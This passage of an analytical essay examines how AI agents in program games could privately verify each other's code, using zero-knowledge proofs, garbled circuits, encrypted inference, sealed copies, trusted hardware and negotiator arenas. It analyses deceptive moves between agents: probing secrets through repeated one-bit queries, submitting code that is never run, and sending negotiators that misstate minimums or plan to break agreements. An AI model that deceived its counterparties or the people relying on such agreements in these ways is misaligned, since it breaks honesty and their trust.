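A can defend itself a little by insisting on a public validator and running it on its own code beforehand. It then knows the honest verdict and can break off if it decrypts a different one. If B's ten answers are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, they will all match the honest verdict only once in 1,024. But breaking off also gives B an answer. Suppose B's program outputs 1 if the threshold is above 100 and 0 otherwise, and A expects a 1. If A decrypts a 0 and breaks off, B knows that a threat of 100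 will work.

### Whether the protocol is zero-knowledge

bryjnar thought that this was probably a zero-knowledge proof, a proof that convinces the verifier of a statement and reveals nothing else. Bamberger and colleagues illustrate the idea with a story adapted from the mathematician Ron Aharoni. A man claims that he can count the needles on a pine tree at a glance. His friend secretly pulls off a handful and asks how many are missing. He compares the tree before and after, and answers correctly. The friend is convinced, because a guess would almost certainly have been wrong, but all she has learned is the number of needles in her own hand, which she could have counted without him.

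Bamberger and colleagues list three conditions that a zero-knowledge proof must meet. First, the verifier accepts true claims. Second, it rejects false claims, except with a tiny probability, even if the prover cheats. Third, even a verifier that cheats could have produced everything it sees by itself, knowing only that the claim is true.

bryjnar's protocol meets the first two conditions for whatever code A submits, if the validator is reliable. It also meets the third as long as B is honest. B sees some encrypted code, which it can't tell from encrypted nonsense, and a 1 with its own signature, which it could have written itself. But a B that asks whether the threshold is at most 100 gets an answer it couldn't have worked out from the fact that A is trustworthy. So the protocol is zero-knowledge only towards partners that follow the rules, and those aren't the partners A is worried about.

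bryjnar's own argument was that B can't repeat the demonstration for anyone else. B might have given A a signed verdict in advance, so a record of the exchange proves nothing to outsiders. That is true, but it only keeps B from passing on its evidence to others, and B can still exploit what it has learned.

### Boxes that open for only one question

bryjnar couldn't think of a way for both sides to be sure which program B had run. There is one, and it is among the standard methods for building zero-knowledge proofs. Bamberger and colleagues describe it with locked boxes, which stand for a kind of encrypted commitment:

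1. A cuts its secret into small pieces, locks each piece in a box and gives B the boxes. B can't see inside, and A can no longer change the contents.
2. B carries out the agreed test on the boxes. At each step it merges two boxes into a new one, which contains the result of that step. At the end, B has a single box that contains the verdict.
3. A merges the keys in the same order. This gives A a key that opens the final box of the agreed test and none of the others, and A sends it to B.
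4. B opens the box and accepts if it contains a 1.

If B merges the boxes differently to ask about the threshold, A's key doesn't fit the resulting box. In bryjnar's protocol, however, A uses the same key to decrypt the answer to any question.

A can send the boxes and the final key together, so it could publish one proof for all its partners, provided everyone trusts a random value that the proof depends on. Scientific American's *How ‘effectively zero-knowledge’ proofs could transform cryptography* describes a recent result by Rahul Ilango on proofs that need only one message. Cryptographers normally show that a proof is safe by constructing a simulator, a procedure that reproduces the proof without knowing the secret. Ilango found that in some cases it is enough that the usual axioms of mathematics can't disprove that a simulator exists. His proofs might in principle leak something, but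 nobody could prove from those axioms that they do. The proofs also never convince anyone of a false statement.

A published proof is convenient for agents that can't talk to each other, but it also helps agents with high thresholds expose the weak ones that stay silent.

### When both programs are secret

The boxes are enough if only A has a secret. But the test often depends on B's code as well, because A cooperates only with programs that cooperate in return. B may not want to publish its code either. The two can then use secure two-party computation, a protocol that lets them compute an agreed function of their secret inputs and learn only its output. Bamberger and colleagues compare it to an imaginary trusted person who takes both secrets, announces the result and disappears. Andrew Yao and others showed in the 1980s that two parties don't need this person for any function a computer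 can calculate in a reasonable time.

Yao's best-known method works like this:

1. A and B write the agreed function as a circuit of simple gates. Each gate turns two bits into one.
2. A picks two random code words for every wire in the circuit, one to stand for 0 and the other for 1.
3. For each gate, A makes a shuffled table with four entries, one for each combination of input bits. Each entry contains the code word for the resulting output, encrypted with the two input code words.
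4. A sends B the tables and the code words for A's own input. B collects the code words for its input through an exchange that hides from A which ones it took.
5. B works through the circuit. It has only one code word for each input wire, so it can open only one entry per table. The last code word stands for the output.

B can't ask about A's threshold here, because the tables compute only the agreed function. A could prepare tables for a different function, but B can demand a zero-knowledge proof that A prepared the right ones.

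In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the function could return 1 if each program cooperates with the other, and 0 if not. Two DupocBots would get a 1, and neither would learn the other's limit on proof length. One side, A, may receive the result first and then stop sending messages, so that the other side, B, never gets it. No two-party protocol can prevent this for every function, but it does little harm here. B defects if it never gets the result, so A learns one bit and gets at most 0 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation.

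### What an agreed function leaves open

The agents still have to choose the function. If they agree on "run B's secret test on A's code", B can again ask anything it likes, so A needs to know the test. But A can then write code to pass it. This is harmless if the test can't be fooled, like DupocBot's search for a proof, but dangerous if the test is a neural network, because A can search offline for a defector that passes. For trade secret cases, Bamberger and colleagues suggest that the two firms supply their programs and the court supplies the test. Agents without a court would have to negotiate the test themselves.

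Repeated queries can leak secrets even if nobody breaks a rule. Suppose A is a DupocBot that considers proofs of up to *k* thousand characters, where *k* is a whole number from 1 to 1,024. B submits a cooperative program, padded so that the shortest proof of its cooperation takes just over 512,000 characters. If the function returns 1, *k* is above 512. B then submits more cooperative programs, each with a longer or shorter proof depending on the previous result, and after ten runs it knows *k*. A series of *n* one-bit results can distinguish at most 2ⁿ possibilities, so A could limit how many results it gives out. The limit would have to cover all its partners together, since they may pool their results.

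A can also submit code that it doesn't run. For example, it could submit DupocBot, receive a 1 and then defect. A could also publish code that it doesn't run, but its partner could then at least compare the code with A's later behaviour, which isn't possible with only a 1.

Bamberger and colleagues stress that a zero-knowledge proof doesn't show that the hidden data is the right data. They propose that the parties first agree on a "base document", such as a hash of the file. Mathematics can guarantee that the hash matches only one file, but the parties need an audit, a witness or the threat of punishment for perjury to guarantee that this file is the right one.

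For source code, remote attestation could provide this second guarantee. The agreed function would hash the file that A submits and return 1 only if the hash matches the one in the chip's signed report and the code passes the test. A should first add a long random string to the file. Without it, if B already knows the whole program except for a threshold between 0 and 1,023, B can hash all 1,024 versions and see which one matches.

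### What private checks cost

bryjnar called fully homomorphic encryption prohibitively expensive and hoped that the cost would come down, which it has. An earlier system named THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-Base, a small language model, on encrypted text with one A100 graphics chip. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, report 24.6 seconds on a chip of the same type. They also had Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, process 128 encrypted tokens (words or parts of words). This took 94.5 seconds on one H100, a newer chip, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, needed 366.4 seconds for the same model and the same number of tokens on one H100. Without encryption, the calculation takes a few milliseconds on such a chip, so even the faster system slows it down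 more than ten thousand times.

These systems also solve an easier problem than bryjnar's, because they encrypt the text but leave the weights readable, and A wants to hide the weights. If the weights are encrypted too, B has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) notes takes substantially more computation than other operations on encrypted data. Fan and colleagues assume that the computer doing the work follows the protocol, which A can't assume about B. Secure two-party computation also has high overhead. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (2026) warns that cryptographic overhead varies so much between families of models that figures for different families can't be compared directly.

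A validator would probably have to run A's network many times. At 94.5 seconds per run, a thousand test inputs would take about 26 hours on one chip. Searching for proofs is worse, because B can't see when the encrypted search has succeeded, so it has to continue to the maximum length every time.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids much of this work because A knows its own code and can do the search without encryption. A then only has to show that it has found a valid proof that it cooperates, and checking such a proof is much quicker than finding one.

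Proofs about language models are also getting faster to produce. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds for GPT-2, a model with 117 million weights, while an older system took 3,601 seconds on the same hardware. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system that hides the weights, takes 388.3 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B. The partner can check that proof in 2.36 seconds. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) reports that another system takes 150 seconds for each token from Llama-3 8B.

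*Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per weight and token. zkLLM takes 30.2 trillionths of a second, while FlashProve, a newer system that also provides zero knowledge, takes 0.56 but ran on a faster chip. A proof about 1,000 tokens from a model with 10 billion weights would therefore take about 302 seconds with zkLLM and 5.6 with FlashProve. Running that model takes 0.02 seconds at a thousand trillion operations a second, so FlashProve's proof takes about 280 times as long, far less than the factor of 10,000 assumed in the example of the 500-word answer. A also has to commit to its weights once, which took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights in *zkLLMPoT* (2026), or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion.

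A proof of this kind shows how the committed model responds to one input, which can be enough for a program game. If the input is B's program and the output is C, B learns that A's program cooperates with it but learns nothing about how A responds to threats. The proof covers only B's program, so A has to produce a new proof for every partner.

### Copies that inspect each other and disappear

Agents that can copy themselves may not need encryption. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) imagines a society of "ems", which are computer emulations of human brains. An em can make a "spur", a copy that does one short task and then ends or retires. If two ems each put a spur into a safe that returns only one bit, the first em can show the second that the second would agree if it knew what the first knows.

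A commenter on bryjnar's post described a setup for checking source code that resembles the secure box DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest. Copies of A and B spend several hours in a sealed computer studying each other's code. Each then reports "enter the agreement", "don't enter" or "maybe" to its original, and the computer deletes everything else.

This is much faster than computing on encrypted data, and the agents don't have to agree on a test in advance, because each copy can use its own judgement. But that freedom brings back the flaw in bryjnar's protocol. B's copy has read all of A's code and can use its report to answer a different question. With three possible reports, seven runs are enough to find a threshold among 1,024 values, since 3⁷ is 2,187. The timing of the report can also carry information. If the copy can answer in any minute of a four-hour session, it has 240 × 3 = 720 possible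 messages, nearly enough to reveal the threshold in a single run. The computer should therefore release all reports at a time fixed in advance.

bryjnar had another objection. For A and B to trust the reports, the computer would need to sign them with their private keys, and it could then sign anything else in their names. The agents can avoid this by giving it keys that are valid only for these reports. The computer still holds both agents' code in readable form, though, so everything depends on the seal.

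Recent proposals would use protected hardware, called trusted execution environments, as the seal. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) applies this hardware to a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. An inventor has to explain an idea before an investor will pay for it, but the investor can then use the idea without paying. Under this proposal, both sides send AI agents into the hardware to negotiate. As *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains, the idea leaves the hardware only as part of a binding agreement, so the inventor does best by telling their agent to disclose everything to the investor's agent.

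The agents may make mistakes, such as paying far too much. *NDAI Agreements* limits the damage by capping what the investor's agent may spend and setting a minimum that the inventor's agent must get, and finds that these limits preserve most of the gains in its model. The model also covers hardware that can protect secrets only up to a certain value. If an idea is worth more than that, the inventor should disclose only part of it, which is still better for both sides than disclosing nothing.

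That limit is a bigger problem for decision algorithms than for most inventions. If breaking the seal costs 1,000, an idea worth 900 is safe inside. But someone who steals an agent's code can exploit the agent in every later deal and sell the code to others, so the code may easily be worth more than 1,000. A cautious agent would put inside only the part of its code that it needs for the present negotiation.

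### Sending a negotiator instead

An agent can go further and submit none of its own code. The idea comes from an online discussion of a debate between the hacker George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky about the dangers of AI. One participant argued that superintelligent AI systems couldn't cooperate by sharing source code, because this would expose them to attack and each would have a reason to send false code. Another replied that each system could instead write a separate negotiator program and send it to a closed arena. The negotiators would read each other's code and reach an agreement, and the arena would reveal only the verdict.

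A negotiator can be a short program like DupocBot, even if the agent behind it is a huge neural network that nobody understands. Its author has good reason to keep it simple, because other negotiators will cooperate only with a program they can assess. The negotiator needs no capitulation threshold or learning rule, so an exploiter that broke into the arena would find little of use. Humans could take part too, although they have no source code to publish.

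The verdict can still reveal private information. Suppose two agents have 10 to divide, and their negotiators give each side the minimum it would accept plus half of what is left. If A's minimum is 4 and B's is 2, A gets 6 and B gets 4. B knows that it got 2 more than its minimum, so it can subtract 2 from A's share of 6 and learn that A's minimum is 4.

This rule also rewards lying. The participant who proposed the arena expected agents to send negotiators that faithfully pursue their objectives, but A can get 7 instead of 6 by sending one that claims a minimum of 6. If B's negotiator also exaggerates and claims 5, the two claims add up to more than 10 and there is no deal. A cruder rule would give each side 5 if both would accept 5, and otherwise there would be no deal. This would avoid both problems, because neither side can gain by lying and B learns only whether A's minimum is above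 5. But it would miss some deals that both sides would accept, for example if A's minimum is 6 and B's is 2.

The first participant's main objection was that no neutral party would enforce the verdict by punishing defection. Each system would therefore send a negotiator that knew nothing of its real plans and was built to win as many concessions as possible. The system would then accept the verdict and break it later.

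The defender of the arena replied that whether agents would respect its verdict was a separate issue. If nobody expects them to, there is no point in discussing how they should negotiate. If people do expect it, the defender argued, the arena removes the security risk, the incentive to send false code and the difficulty of understanding the other side. The defender is right about the security risk, because the agents' own code never enters the arena. The claim about false code is less convincing, because an agent that no longer has to lie about how it works can still lie about what it will do after the verdict.

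The defender also argued that intelligent agents can find out whether others will respect a verdict, as they can any other fact. Lying about it, in the defender's view, only moves the conflict to another level, where both sides would again gain by avoiding it. But both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma would gain by avoiding mutual defection, and that doesn't stop either from defecting. If two DupocBots agree in the arena that both sides will cooperate, each owner still gets 3 instead of 2 by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it.

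Whether a verdict needs enforcement depends on the game. In Chicken, the arena could toss a coin to decide which driver swerves. That driver gets −1 for swerving but would get −10 for crashing into the other, so he obeys without any threat of punishment. Agents who expect to meet again may also respect a verdict in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If cheating ends all later cooperation, a cheat gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of another round is always above one third. In a single Prisoner's Dilemma between strangers, the arena has to make the moves itself, as the shared computer does in Tennenholtz's program game.
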